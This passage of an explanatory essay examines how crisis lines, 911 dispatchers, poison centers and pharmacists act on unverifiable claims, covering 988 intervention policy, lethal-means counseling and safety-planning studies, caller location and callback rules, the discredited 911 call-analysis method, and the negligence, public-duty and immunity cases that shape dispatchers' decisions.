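A more serious gap is that the figures don't show whether police or paramedics responded, whether anyone used force, whether a hospital admitted the person, or whether the person survived. Nobody can tell from them how many dispatches were false alarms. Better records would only partly solve this, because if someone is alive a week later, the visit may have saved them or they may never have been going to attempt suicide.

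### Putting distance between a person and the means

Most of what counselors do about imminent risk doesn't involve responders. One of the simplest steps is lethal-means counseling. The counselor asks whether the person has thought about how they would attempt suicide and whether they have access to what they would use. They then agree on how to put it out of reach, such as by giving it to a neighbor or asking a relative to lock it away. If the person won't part with it, moving to another room or going out to meet a friend still creates some distance.

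The reasoning is that an acute suicidal crisis often passes, so an obstacle may save a life even if a determined person could get around it. The caller can also agree to an obstacle without promising to live or accepting treatment.

Some of the best evidence comes from policies that restrict access for whole groups. Lubin and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy reducing access to firearms in adolescents*, studied the Israeli army after it stopped many soldiers from taking their rifles home on weekends. Suicides fell by about 40%, mostly because fewer soldiers shot themselves on weekends, while weekday suicides did not change significantly. The study compared suicides before and after the policy change and had no control group. But the weekday figures make it less likely that soldiers' mental health had improved generally, and they give little sign that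 soldiers waited until Monday.

A counselor can't enforce a rule as an army can, and has to ask callers to get rid of the means of suicide. In the calls that Gould and colleagues studied, only 65 of 491 people (13.2%) agreed to do so. Some of the others may have had nothing to get rid of, so the rate among callers who had the means was probably higher. The counselor also can't check whether a caller has kept a promise. A relative in the house can, and the 988 guide recommends asking people who call about someone else whether they could remove the means themselves.

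### Safety plans and follow-up calls

Lethal-means counseling is usually one part of a safety plan, a short list that the counselor and the caller write together. The plan covers the warning signs of a crisis, ways the caller can cope alone, people and places that can distract them, whom to ask for help, and how to make their surroundings safer. The caller can use it after the call ends.

The main study of safety plans combined with follow-up calls took place in hospitals. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covered 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five of them, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then phoned to check the patient's risk and revise the plan. The other four provided usual care.

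Over the next six months, about 3.0% of the patients with safety plans and 5.3% of the others showed suicidal behavior, which includes attempting suicide and preparing to attempt it. That is a reduction of just over 40%, or one fewer patient with suicidal behavior for every 44 who received the plan and calls. Patients with safety plans were also about twice as likely to attend outpatient mental health care.

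The researchers did not randomly assign patients or hospitals, so differences between the two groups of hospitals could explain some of the gap. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. The results may not apply fully to a crisis line, because the hospital staff met their patients in person, had their medical records and knew how to reach them.

Even so, this is better evidence than anyone seems to have for involuntary intervention, and a false alarm does very little harm. Someone who was never going to attempt suicide loses half an hour writing a plan and answers a few phone calls. In the threshold rule, *F* is so small that a counselor should offer a plan to anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, without first deciding whether the danger is imminent.

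### Did suicides fall after 988 began?

The three-digit number, 988, replaced a longer one in July 2022, and federal funding increased greatly. Patel, Liu and Jena used death records from before the change to predict how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide by the end of 2024. They predicted 39,901 deaths, but the actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

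A forecast can be wrong for many reasons, so the researchers made several comparisons. Among people aged 65 and over, who use the line less, suicides were 4.5% below the forecast. In England, which had no similar change, suicides among young people did not fall in the same way. Young people's suicides were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, compared with 10.6% below in the ten states where they grew least, by 24%.

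The comparison between states suggests that 988 reduced deaths but doesn't explain the whole fall. Calls grew about six times as much in the first group, yet the fall in deaths was less than twice as large. A straight line through the two results would predict a fall of about 9% in a state where calls didn't grow at all. Texting could explain some of that 9%, since young people may prefer it and GAO found that text volume rose by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025. But Shastri (2026) points out in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that the US suicide rate was also falling more generally.

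A second study, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* by Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, compared states by how many calls their own centers had failed to answer before 988. The states that had missed the most calls had the most to gain, and they did begin answering many more calls locally, but the study found no detectable fall in suicide deaths as a result.

These results can both be right. Hansen and colleagues tested whether improving a state's own call centers reduced deaths there. Their method would miss any benefit that reached all states equally, such as the benefit of a number that is easier to remember. Patel and colleagues' method could capture that benefit, but it could also count improvements with other causes as effects of 988. The line seems likely to have saved some young people, but the figure of 4,372 fewer deaths than predicted probably overstates how many.

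Neither study can show whether involuntary intervention helps. Fewer than one in 100 calls lead to it, so 988 could save many lives through conversation even if every involuntary visit were useless. The line could also save lives overall even if its intervention policy scared some people away.

### Is overriding a caller worth the harm?

The 988 Lifeline defends intervention in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2024), arguing that suicidal people are usually ambivalent and that someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably still has some wish to live. Severe distress can also stop a person from seeing other ways out, and psychosis or drugs may further impair their judgment. On this view, refusing help during a crisis is weak evidence of what the person would want a week later.

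The argument about ambivalence is plausible, and the eight callers who changed their minds during an attempt are an example of it. But it applies less well to people who call a crisis line for company or advice, on the understanding that they will stay in control. Their decision to call can't count as hidden consent to a police visit.

The Lifeline also acknowledges that police are armed and that their encounters with people in distress have ended in injury and death, with greater risks for people of color, LGBTQ people and disabled people. A visit can also reveal a young person's sexuality or gender identity to their parents. It can leave someone with ambulance and hospital bills when money problems may have been part of the reason they were suicidal, and it can discourage them from asking for help again.

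How much these harms matter depends on how often a visit prevents a death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted visit does 10 units of harm and a death does 1,000. If responders prevent one in five of the deaths otherwise expected, *M* is 200 and the threshold for sending them is 10/210, or about 5%. If they prevent only one in 100, *M* is 10 and the threshold is 50%. Nobody has measured the real share of deaths prevented, and the Lifeline itself calls the effectiveness of a police response questionable.

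Some critics would reject this calculation altogether. If people have a right to refuse help, as Trans Lifeline's position implies, a high probability of death is not enough to justify ignoring their refusal. Defenders of intervention can reply that this right applies only to settled decisions, and that a counselor can't confirm by phone during a crisis that a decision is settled. That is a strong reason to try to delay a suicide, but a weaker reason to keep someone in a hospital after the crisis has passed.

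The policy's effect on people who never call could matter more than its effect on callers. The worry is that a strict rule drives away genuine callers, or teaches them to say no when the counselor asks about suicide, whereas the services discussed earlier worried that a generous rule would attract false claims. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital.

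Suppose 700 of every 100,000 calls lead to an involuntary visit, which is close to the real rate, and one visit in 50 saves a life, which is an invented figure. The visits would then save 14 lives. If an ordinary conversation saves one caller in 1,000, the policy would have to scare away 14,000 people to cancel that benefit. But the people most afraid of intervention may be those in the most danger. If a conversation would save one in 100 of them, scaring away 1,400 would cancel the benefit.

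The poll doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because people who worry about the police may call anyway. A better study would compare how many people call, and how much they disclose, when a line promises never to intervene without consent and when it doesn't. Trans Lifeline's approach would allow this comparison with 988, though the two lines' callers differ in many other ways.

Until someone does that research, the case for overriding a caller is strongest when an attempt is already in progress, because the counselor doesn't have to predict what the person will do and an ambulance crew can treat an injury or a poisoning whatever its cause. The case is much weaker when someone has described a plan but not acted on it, because the counselor's prediction is unreliable and the response may do harm. A mobile crisis team would be a better choice for many of these people, since it reduces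 *F* without leaving them alone, but some communities still don't have one.

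## What location, callbacks and follow-up add

Dispatchers, poison specialists and crisis counselors believe much of what strangers tell them, but they usually also have a callback number and some idea of where the caller is. One view is that they can trust callers because of these checks, which callers rarely notice. Another is that the checks explain little of this trust, since a phone's location is no evidence that someone beside it has stopped breathing.

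The second view fits most of the evidence better. But location and callbacks also help services find people, deter some hoaxes and catch mistakes, and a few generous practices would be reckless without them.

### What arrives with a 911 call

The Code of Federal Regulations' *911 Service* requires US wireless carriers to send the caller's phone number and location to the 911 center. For 80% of calls, the location must be either a street address with an apartment or room number (a "dispatchable location") or map coordinates accurate to within 50 meters. If carriers report the phone's height, it must be accurate to within 3 meters for 80% of calls from phones that can measure it.

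A circle with a 50-meter radius covers almost two acres, which in a city may include several apartment buildings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, acknowledged in *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) that very few wireless calls arrive with a dispatchable location. It also found that the height data is often unusable, because carriers measure height from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface and few 911 centers can convert that to a floor number. The FCC proposed measuring from the ground instead, but the regulation still used the old format in August 2026. Searching the wrong floor delays help, which can be dangerous because a one-minute increase in response time raises mortality, according to the FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024).

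Carriers must put through 911 calls even from phones whose accounts they can't validate, and such a phone may have no number to call back. The rule lets more anonymous callers through so that dispatchers miss fewer emergencies.

Internet calling creates another gap. A fixed telephone service must automatically provide a dispatchable location, according to the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But people can use an internet phone account almost anywhere, and if the provider can't detect where they are, it may have to rely on an address the customer typed in months ago. Callers can also "spoof" a number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. A swatter who spoofs a local number and dials a center's ordinary ten-digit line avoids the 911 location system altogether, so the checks are weakest against people who plan a deception.

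Location, callbacks and follow-up probably deter casual pranksters. In Franklin County, Ohio, prank calls declined after a public service announcement told children that 911 centers know where they are calling from, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Misuse and Abuse of 911*. But a known location deters callers only if it can help identify them. In 1994, San Diego police kept getting 911 hang-ups from 20 pay phones near the Mexican border, but didn't know who had used them. Some of the callers were drug dealers and unlicensed taxi drivers trying to draw officers away. Calls fell by half after the police put up warning signs and persuaded the owners to remove ten of the phones.

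### Calls, texts and chats to 988

The 988 Lifeline uses location mainly to choose a crisis center. GAO reports that since September 2024 it has routed calls by the caller's approximate location instead of the first six digits of the phone number. The largest carriers already send this information, and smaller ones have until December 14, 2026. Routing by location is meant to connect callers with counselors who know the local clinics and mobile crisis teams. An approximate location is enough for that but too vague to guide an ambulance.

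The Lifeline still routes texts by area code and chats by a zip code the user enters. A texter who moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their number will be matched with Ohio. The FCC has ordered nationwide carriers to send approximate location with texts by April 16, 2027, and smaller carriers by October 16, 2028. Chats go through a website, so the rule doesn't cover them.

A counselor answering these texts and chats is the closest human counterpart to an AI assistant. Both work only from typed words and can't hear the person's voice, breathing or background noise. They also can't confirm a zip code, and the person can leave at any moment. Some counselors handle several conversations at once. National backup centers, whose staff know less about local services, answered about 58% of texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025.

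The main difference is that the counselor can send emergency responders. But that is hard to do if the person won't say where they are, so a counselor answering texts or chats depends even more on persuasion than one answering calls. The Lifeline still offers text and chat, which made up about a third of its 19.1 million contacts in that period. That is about 6 million contacts with people it may be unable to find.

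### Three uses of a callback

A callback can confirm a claim, resume a lost call or reveal how a case turned out. Only the first use checks the caller's honesty, and it works best when the person who took the call chooses whom to call. Pharmacists do this when they call a doctor's listed number to check a telephone order for oxycodone.

Dispatchers call back after silent calls and hang-ups to ask whether there is an emergency. The callback reaches the same phone, so the answer is weaker evidence than an independent source would give. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, dispatchers usually send an officer if nobody answers or the explanation is unsatisfactory. A few centers skip the callback and send officers immediately, in case a criminal answers the phone.

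Dispatchers in Loves Park found a better source for some of these calls by using the phone's location to work out whom to ask. When someone hangs up on 911 from a pay phone in a mall, bowling alley or school, the dispatchers ask security or the manager to look, and send officers only if that person confirms an emergency. They have handled 12% of hang-up calls this way.

Dispatchers and poison specialists both call back when a call is cut off. This lets them finish their questions and instructions, but it gives them no new evidence that the caller was truthful.

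Poison centers and crisis lines make the most use of callbacks to learn the outcome. Poison Control tells callers that follow-up matters because its specialists give treatment advice without seeing the patient. A 988 center must confirm that the responders it sent reached the person.

Follow-up can also change the original decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless hospital trip does 1 unit of harm and leaving a poisoned child at home does 99. A specialist should then send any child with more than a 1% chance of serious poisoning to the hospital. If a call two hours later would catch four in five of the mistakes in time, the expected harm of leaving a poisoned child at home falls to about 20, and the threshold rises to about 5%. More families can safely stay at home, even though the specialist knows no more about the child. The benefit depends on reaching those families, and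 webPOISONCONTROL's automated follow-up reached fewer than a third of its home cases.

### A screening trial in California

Callers do notice a check if they have to pass it before anyone will help. The California Highway Patrol tried such a check in the San Francisco Bay Area in January 2001. It had handled more than six million wireless 911 calls in 2000, and 40–60% of such calls each month were accidental, according to Government Technology's *911 -- Hold Please*. Many phones had a one-touch 911 button that people pressed by mistake while carrying the phone in a pocket or purse, and one phone called 911 53 times in a day. Operators had to call back when a line was silent, while other callers waited.

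During busy periods, a recorded message asked callers to press a key or, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, to say yes. If a caller did neither after hearing the message twice, the system ended the call. The average wait for a dispatcher fell from 93 to 8 seconds over five weeks.

The Highway Patrol stopped its planned six-month trial after about six weeks, and accounts of the reason differ. Government Technology, which interviewed officials at the time, reported that some phones locked their keypads after the user pressed the 911 button, so a genuine caller might be unable to press a key. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing instead cites a carrier's lawyers, who suggested they might sue, and representatives of deaf people. Police Magazine's *Reducing Response to Non-Emergency 911 Calls* (2009) also mentions deaf advocates. All of these may have contributed. The keypad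 problem and the deaf advocates' objection both arose because some people in real danger could not respond to the recording.

A Highway Patrol spokeswoman argued that the system would lose little by dropping calls from small children or semiconscious people, because operators couldn't locate callers who were unable to say where they were. That was a fair point in 2001, but it is much weaker now that most calls arrive with coordinates.

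Ending the trial probably hurt people too, though nobody could identify them. An extra 85 seconds on hold matters a great deal to someone in cardiac arrest. The congestion lasted for years. In 2007, 42% of California's wireless 911 calls reached a busy operator or failed to connect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wait times drop for cellphone 911 calls in California* (2010). The figure had fallen to 5% by late 2010.

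The United Kingdom has a similar screen, which asks mobile callers to press 5 twice and connects those who do directly to the police. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports about 25 true emergencies among more than 14,000 mobile calls a day, apparently meaning silent calls. At that rate, sending police to every call would be worthwhile only if missing an emergency were about 560 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. A screen is easier to defend when real emergencies are that rare, provided that people who can't speak can still pass it.

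### Judging honesty from a caller's words

Police have also tried to judge callers by how they talk. Tracy Harpster, a deputy police chief from Ohio, promotes a method called 911 call analysis, which he says can reveal whether a caller is guilty of the crime they are reporting. In *Nine-One-One Homicide Calls and Statement Analysis*, Adams and Harpster (2008) examined 100 homicide calls and found that 67% of innocent callers asked for help for the victim, compared with 34% of guilty ones. Even on those figures, a third of innocent callers would look suspicious because they didn't ask for help for the victim.

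The method grew into a checklist called the COPS Scale, with 15 signs of innocence and 38 of guilt. According to ProPublica, saying "blood" counts as a sign of guilt on the scale, but saying "bleeding" doesn't. ProPublica's 2022 investigation found more than 100 cases in 26 states in which the method played a pivotal role.

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the results. *Truth or Lie* (O'Donnell, Huffman and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier attempts, in which four of 28 signs and six of 43 signs distinguished honest callers from deceptive ones. *Validity concerns of the Considering Offender Probability Statements Scale* (2025) found that the checklist could not separate the two groups in 100 homicide calls, and that the effects its creators had reported looked improbably large. In *Evaluation of the 911 considering offender probability in statements scale* (2025), police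 officers using the checklist misjudged about four in ten calls and often disagreed about which signs were present.

Susan Adams, who developed the method with Harpster, told ProPublica that police should consider the signs together and alongside the facts of the case. Combining signs helps if each is weak evidence, but it adds nothing if they don't distinguish the two groups, and several of these signs were more common in the wrong group.

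People don't do much better without the checklist. O'Donnell and colleagues played 32 real calls about missing children to 20 law enforcement officers and 20 other staff. In half of the calls, the caller was concealing what they knew about the child's death. The officers judged 64% of the calls correctly, and the other staff judged 51% correctly, about the same as guessing.

The officers' 64% accuracy would be of little use in practice, because most callers are honest. They recognized 58% of the false calls but also disbelieved 30% of the true ones. If ten in every 1,000 calls were false (an invented figure), they would catch about six of the ten and suspect 297 honest callers.

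Emotion seems especially likely to mislead listeners. *From Caller to Suspect* (Bean, Wulff and colleagues, 2026) found that both police and laypeople were less suspicious of callers who sounded emotional and urgent. But participants in the missing-children study noted strong emotion more often in false calls (29%) than in true ones (22%). People react to trauma in many ways, and a killer has a reason to fake grief.

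These judgments can harm innocent callers. A dispatcher thought something was "off" about Thomas Perez's 911 call, and Perez later falsely confessed to killing his father, who was alive. Russ Faria spent three and a half years in prison for his wife's murder after a dispatch supervisor testified that his call sounded staged. He was acquitted at a second trial. Police still pay for training in the method, according to the Innocence Project's *This Police Method Is Used to Infer Guilt From 911 Calls*.

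Dispatchers are therefore right not to base response codes on whether a caller seems honest. They do better to check the story against outside facts, such as whether the location matches or whether anyone else has called from a crowded street. Someone reading typed messages has even fewer cues, and there is little reason to expect word choice to reveal more there.

### How much generosity would survive

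Without location, callbacks and follow-up, services could still give advice and low-risk supplies freely, but they would have to limit their help where a false claim could do serious harm.

Without location, callbacks or follow-up, dispatchers would still believe most callers, as they did in 2000, when California's wireless calls came without a location. They could still teach any caller CPR, because the caller does the compressions. But they could no longer send help to someone unable to speak, and hoaxers would have less reason to fear being caught. It would also be harder to justify sending armed police on one person's word.

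Pharmacists could keep giving out naloxone, which New Jersey already supplies to people who give no name. Emergency supplies could also mostly continue, since the main check is the record of an earlier prescription and the rules already assume the prescriber can't be reached. Telephone orders for oxycodone would probably have to stop, because any good impersonator could place one.

If they couldn't follow up, poison specialists could still reassure the parent of a child who had swallowed something harmless, but they would send more borderline cases to a hospital. NHS 111 would also refer many more people for urgent care if its clinicians couldn't call patients back and lower the urgency ratings that call handlers had assigned.

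Crisis counselors would lose the least without location, callbacks and follow-up, because most of their work is conversation. But they could no longer send responders to someone who refused to say where they were. Trans Lifeline already chooses not to do this. A 988 counselor, however, would have no other way to reach a person who had taken an overdose and stopped replying.

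## Licenses, liability and immunity behind human discretion

A pharmacist who dispenses recklessly can lose their license, but a 911 dispatcher who carelessly fails to send an ambulance is hard to sue. Both facts help explain why professionals may act on claims they can't check. Some people think this discretion is safe because society can punish those who misuse it. Others think it is possible only because the law protects people who make honest mistakes, since few would make such decisions all day if each error could end in court.

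The two explanations make opposite predictions. Protecting people from punishment should make their decisions worse if punishment keeps them careful, but better if fear of punishment distorts their judgment.

### What a license does

A license is legal permission to do work that other people may not do. To get one, a US pharmacist must earn a degree, pass exams and register with a state board by name. A patient who complains can therefore find out who made the decision. The board can investigate, order retraining, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the license. A pharmacist who loses the license can't simply take the same job at another pharmacy.

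A pharmacist who notices a dangerous dose usually does so because she studied pharmacology, and she would probably notice it even if the board never punished anyone. It is easy to mistake this effect of the entry test for an effect of the threat of discipline.

Dispatchers more often have a certificate than a personal license. Mississippi, for example, sets minimum training and certification standards for people who answer 911 calls, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. Dispatchers work under their center's protocols, and if a call goes wrong, the family usually sues the city or county. The center can fire a dispatcher, but they have less to lose than someone who spent years qualifying.

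In practice, pharmacists have less freedom than dispatchers to believe strangers, though they should have more if the threat to a license were what made discretion safe. The difference has more to do with what each is asked to provide. The same pharmacist can hand naloxone to almost anyone but has a corresponding responsibility to question a doubtful oxycodone prescription.

Licensing matters more when one professional vouches to another for a stranger, as when a prescriber phones in an emergency order for oxycodone. The pharmacist can act on the order because a registered prescriber is answerable for it.

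### When a mistake counts as negligence

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Someone who sues for it generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. A bad outcome alone does not prove negligence. If a caller describes a heart attack as indigestion and the dispatcher asks every question on the script, the dispatcher may have missed an emergency without being negligent.

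The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in 1947. People are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Hand's formula gives the same answer as the threshold rule because both compare the expected burden of acting with the expected harm of not acting.

In theory, lawsuits should push people toward the right decision, but only if both errors are equally likely to be punished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *F* is 10 and *M* is 90, so the right threshold is 10%. If a pharmacist bears half of each harm, she compares 5 with 45, and her threshold is still 10%. But if she bears all of *F* and only a tenth of *M*, because patients she turns away rarely complain, she compares 10 with 9. Her threshold is then 10/19, or about 53%, and she will refuse many people she should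 help.

Immunity from both kinds of lawsuit removes this distortion, but it also removes the financial reason to be careful. The decision then depends on training, protocols and conscience.

### The public-duty rule

Many people who sue over a 911 call fail at the first step because the court finds that the city owed them no duty. Under the public-duty rule, a city owes police protection and emergency response to the public as a whole, so an injured person can't sue merely because the city provided these services carelessly.

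New York's highest court applied the rule in *Riss v. City of New York* (1968). A rejected suitor had threatened Linda Riss for more than six months, and she had repeatedly asked the police for help. In June 1959, a caller told her it was her "last chance". She begged the police again, and they refused. The next day, a man hired by the suitor threw lye in her face, blinding her in one eye.

The court dismissed her claim. Judge Breitel reasoned that if people could sue over inadequate protection, courts would end up deciding where a city sends its limited number of police. He thought elected officials should make that choice.

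Judge Keating, dissenting, summarized the city's position as "Because we owe a duty to everybody, we owe it to nobody." He argued that the police needed only to act reasonably, by looking into a threat first and doing more if the evidence for it grew. He accepted that their response to Riss's first complaints had been adequate, but by June other witnesses could support her account.

Keating also called the fear of financial ruin a myth, because New York City was paying less than $8 million a year on about 10,000 claims, from a budget of more than $6 billion. Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule he wanted to abolish was already keeping most claims like Riss's out of the total.

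The main exception applies when someone relies on a promise of help. In October 1976, Amalia De Long called 911 and said a burglar was trying to break into her house in Kenmore, a village next to Buffalo. The house was about 1,300 feet from the Kenmore police station. The call-taker answered, "Okay, right away," but he wrote down 219 Victoria instead of 319 and assumed she meant Victoria Avenue in Buffalo rather than Victoria Boulevard in Kenmore. When officers reported that the address didn't exist, the dispatcher assumed the call was fake and took no further action. About 13 minutes after she had called, De Long ran out of her house, bleeding from stab wounds, and she died soon afterward.

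In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), the court upheld an $800,000 verdict against the city and the county. Judge Wachtler wrote that the promise of help may have persuaded the caller to stay in the house instead of seeking help elsewhere. He also wrote that even well-run emergency services will make some mistakes, and that not every mistake justifies damages. These mistakes were hard to excuse because the call-taker hadn't asked for the caller's name or town, or repeated the address. When officers couldn't find the address, the dispatcher also skipped the required procedure of replaying the recording or checking a street directory.

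*Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987) turned the exception into a four-part test. The city must have taken on a duty to act for the injured person, through promises or actions. Its staff must have known that doing nothing could lead to harm, and they must have had some direct contact with the injured person. That person must have justifiably relied on the city's undertaking.

The Cuffy family failed the last part. A police lieutenant had promised to deal with a violent tenant "first thing in the morning", so the family unpacked their bags and stayed. By midday Eleanor Cuffy could see that no police had come. The tenants attacked that evening, and the court held that by then the family could no longer reasonably rely on the promise.

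It makes sense to treat broken promises differently because someone who believes help is coming may not call a neighbor or leave the house, as they still could if the police had refused. The service has then made the danger worse instead of merely failing to reduce it.

But the exception works badly for people too ill to call. In *Laratro v City of New York* (2006), a man had a stroke at his desk and a coworker called 911 from a few feet away. The ambulance took 35 minutes, allegedly because the operator had passed the case on as someone "sick". The coworker testified that she would have arranged a car if she had known about the delay. The court dismissed the case because the man had not spoken to the operator or relied on the promise himself, and only close family could do so for him.

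The exception also gives cities a bad incentive. Riss had no claim after the police refused to help her, while De Long's family won because the call-taker had reassured her. A city that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would tell its staff to promise nothing, even though callers need to know whether to wait for an ambulance or start driving.

New York still requires all four parts of the test, as its highest court confirmed in *Maldovan v County of Erie*. The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, abandoned the public-duty rule in a 2016 case about a 911 call and left the matter to immunity statutes, according to a summary by AELE, a publisher of police case law.

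### Immunity and gross negligence

Immunity statutes protect emergency services even where a court finds that they owed the caller a duty. Law Enforcement Action Partnership's *LEAP Community Responder Liability Report* (2024) finds that in most states, cities are liable if first responders drive negligently, but for most other kinds of harm the victim must show at least gross negligence, meaning carelessness extreme enough to show disregard for others' safety.

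This makes it easier to sue over an ambulance that crashes on the way to a false alarm than over one that a dispatcher carelessly failed to send. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make dispatchers reluctant to send ambulances. They send them readily, so they must do so mainly for other reasons.

Tennessee's statute (FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 29. Remedies and Special Proceedings § 29-20-108*) is a typical example. It protects 911 staff who keep up the training state law requires, and it separately protects those who coach a caller through CPR. The protections for CPR instructions and for the local boards that run 911 services don't cover gross negligence.

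Tennessee courts have had to decide how early that limit applies. One night in February 2019, a mudslide washed away part of a mountain highway, and a driver called 911 to warn that the road was "cut off", according to the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Lawson Majority Opinion* (2023). Steven Lawson died, and his family sued over the response. Day on Torts' *Gross negligence GTLA claim against 911 board could proceed* reports that a court later held that alleging gross negligence was enough to remove the 911 board's immunity at that stage, before anyone had proved it.

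It is also hard to predict where courts will draw the line between ordinary and gross negligence. In a Michigan case, a patient at a healthcare facility had a heart attack and many of the 911 calls for him went unanswered. The State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Greene v. Choroba* (2021) explains that the appeals court treated the operator's possible gross negligence as a question of fact, so the operator couldn't end the case before trial. Immunity therefore protects dispatchers better from losing a lawsuit than from having to go through one.

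Some states also let callers win lawsuits over much smaller errors. Ruth Helen Harrion called 911 in Jackson, Mississippi, about a prowler outside her home. The dispatcher didn't tell her to stay on the line, and after the call ended the man broke in and killed her. The state's supreme court held the city liable for $500,000, as Claims Journal (2022) reported.

Florida takes a more useful approach. Under the Florida Senate's *Emergency Medical Dispatch Act* (2025), courts presume that medical dispatchers were not negligent if they used recognized protocols and their agency met national standards for training and operations. The presumption gives centers a reason to invest in training before anyone is hurt, but it may also discourage dispatchers from departing from the script when they have good reason to.

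### The Greene County dispatcher

Prosecutors very rarely charge a dispatcher for deciding not to send help. The Bradford Era's *Pa. dispatcher who didn't send ambulance charged in 2020 death* (2022) reports one exception, in Greene County, Pennsylvania.

In July 2020, Kelly Titchenell called 911 to request an ambulance for her mother, Diania Kronk, 54, who lived about half an hour from a hospital. *Involuntary manslaughter case dropped against 911 dispatcher in Pennsylvania woman's death* (Scolforo, 2024) describes the recording of the call. Titchenell said her mother had been drinking heavily for weeks, was losing weight and turning yellow, and might die. The dispatcher, Leon Price, questioned her for about four minutes. He said he would send an ambulance, but added that "we really need to make sure she's willing to go" and asked Titchenell to call again from the house. She replied that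 the house had no cell service and she couldn't find her mother's landline.

Price never sent an ambulance. Titchenell found her mother, Kronk, naked on the porch, talking incoherently and insisting that she was OK. Titchenell didn't call again because she thought her uncle would soon check on Kronk. He found Kronk dead from internal bleeding the next day.

Price doesn't seem to have thought Titchenell was lying. He treated a possible refusal as a reason not to send help, like the dispatcher who sent nobody to a man with a reported stroke earlier that year.

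Titchenell sued in June 2022. Less than two weeks later, the district attorney charged Price with involuntary manslaughter and then accused three county emergency officials of obstructing the investigation. A judge dismissed the charges against the officials in November 2023, finding "not a scintilla of evidence" that they had acted maliciously or blocked investigators, according to TribLive.

A judge had allowed the manslaughter charge to go to trial, but a new district attorney, Brianna Vanata, withdrew it in June 2024, a week before the trial. She cited an August 2020 memo in which the investigator wrote that Price may not have had proper training and that his actions did not justify a criminal charge. Her predecessor, whom she had beaten in a primary, said there was ample evidence and called her decision political.

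Price lost his job as a dispatcher and went to work in maintenance for the county. The family's lawsuit resumed the same month, according to Jones's *Federal lawsuit against Greene 911 officials resumes after two-year pause*. Such cases are difficult in Pennsylvania because state law protects 911 staff from liability except for "willful or wanton misconduct", a higher standard than gross negligence, as FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 35 Pa.C.S.A. Health and Safety § 5311.1. Immunity* shows.

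This prosecution was close to useless as a way to make dispatchers more careful. It began two years after the call, ended nearly two years after that, and depended on who held office. If poor training contributed to Kronk's death, convicting Price would not have fixed the training.

Employers can act much faster. In July 2026, a 99-year-old woman in Milwaukee waited more than two and a half hours for help after being beaten in her home, because two call-takers had classed the first calls as "welfare checks". By September 1 both had resigned to avoid being fired, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee 911 delay* (2026). Wisconsin's immunity law, which limits lawsuits against public employees, did not protect their jobs.

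### Legal protection in the other services

Legal protection for providing naloxone is some of the clearest, because many states shield people who supply it or give it in good faith. But many pharmacies kept refusing customers after the law changed, so removing legal risk doesn't seem to be enough to get pharmacies to supply it.

Emergency supply laws mostly give pharmacists permission, which protects them less than immunity would. Refusing is usually still safer for the pharmacist, but it can endanger a patient who has no insulin.

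Poison specialists are in a different position because many are licensed nurses or pharmacists. Careless advice could lead to a malpractice claim or a complaint to a licensing board, although state law or a center's public status may limit what a patient can recover. Their best defense is often the case record, which shows what the caller said and which guideline the specialist followed.

A crisis counselor who doesn't send responders may be blamed by the family if the caller dies, and one who does may face a complaint from the caller about an unwanted police visit. The 988 policy helps by giving counselors a standard to follow, but legal protection varies by state. Wisconsin protects dispatchers who transfer a caller to the national crisis hotline, unless the dispatchers are grossly negligent or worse, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. That removes one reason for a dispatcher to send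 police to someone who mainly needs to talk.

### Does liability improve decisions?

Judges have argued for decades, with little data, about whether liability improves public services or deters them. Keating wrote in 1968 that liability had led public bodies to adopt better procedures, much as workers' compensation had made factories safer. In *Laratro*, Judge Smith gave the opposite rationale for the public-duty rule, that the threat of lawsuits "might deter or paralyze useful activity". Florida's supreme court split 4–3 on a similar question after sheriff's deputies failed to call an ambulance for an elderly woman they couldn't wake. The majority let agencies be sued over such safety checks, and the dissenters warned that agencies would stop doing them (Insurance Journal (2009)).

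The better evidence comes from doctors in US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but relatives treated there could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) found that doctors gave somewhat less intensive care to patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that fear of lawsuits leads to some unnecessary treatment.

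*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (2014), by Daniel Waxman and colleagues, examined three states that had made it much harder to sue emergency physicians by requiring proof of gross negligence. The physicians kept ordering scans and admitting patients at about the same rates.

The two results may differ because the military patients couldn't sue at all, while a gross negligence rule still allows some suits. Doctors may also not know exactly what the law says, or may keep old habits after it changes. Neither study supports the idea that ordinary malpractice suits are what keep patients safe.

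There seems to be no comparable study of dispatchers. Researchers could compare recorded calls before and after a state changes its immunity rules, at centers that use the same protocol. They would need to count ambulances sent needlessly as well as missed emergencies, because a center can miss fewer emergencies by sending more ambulances.

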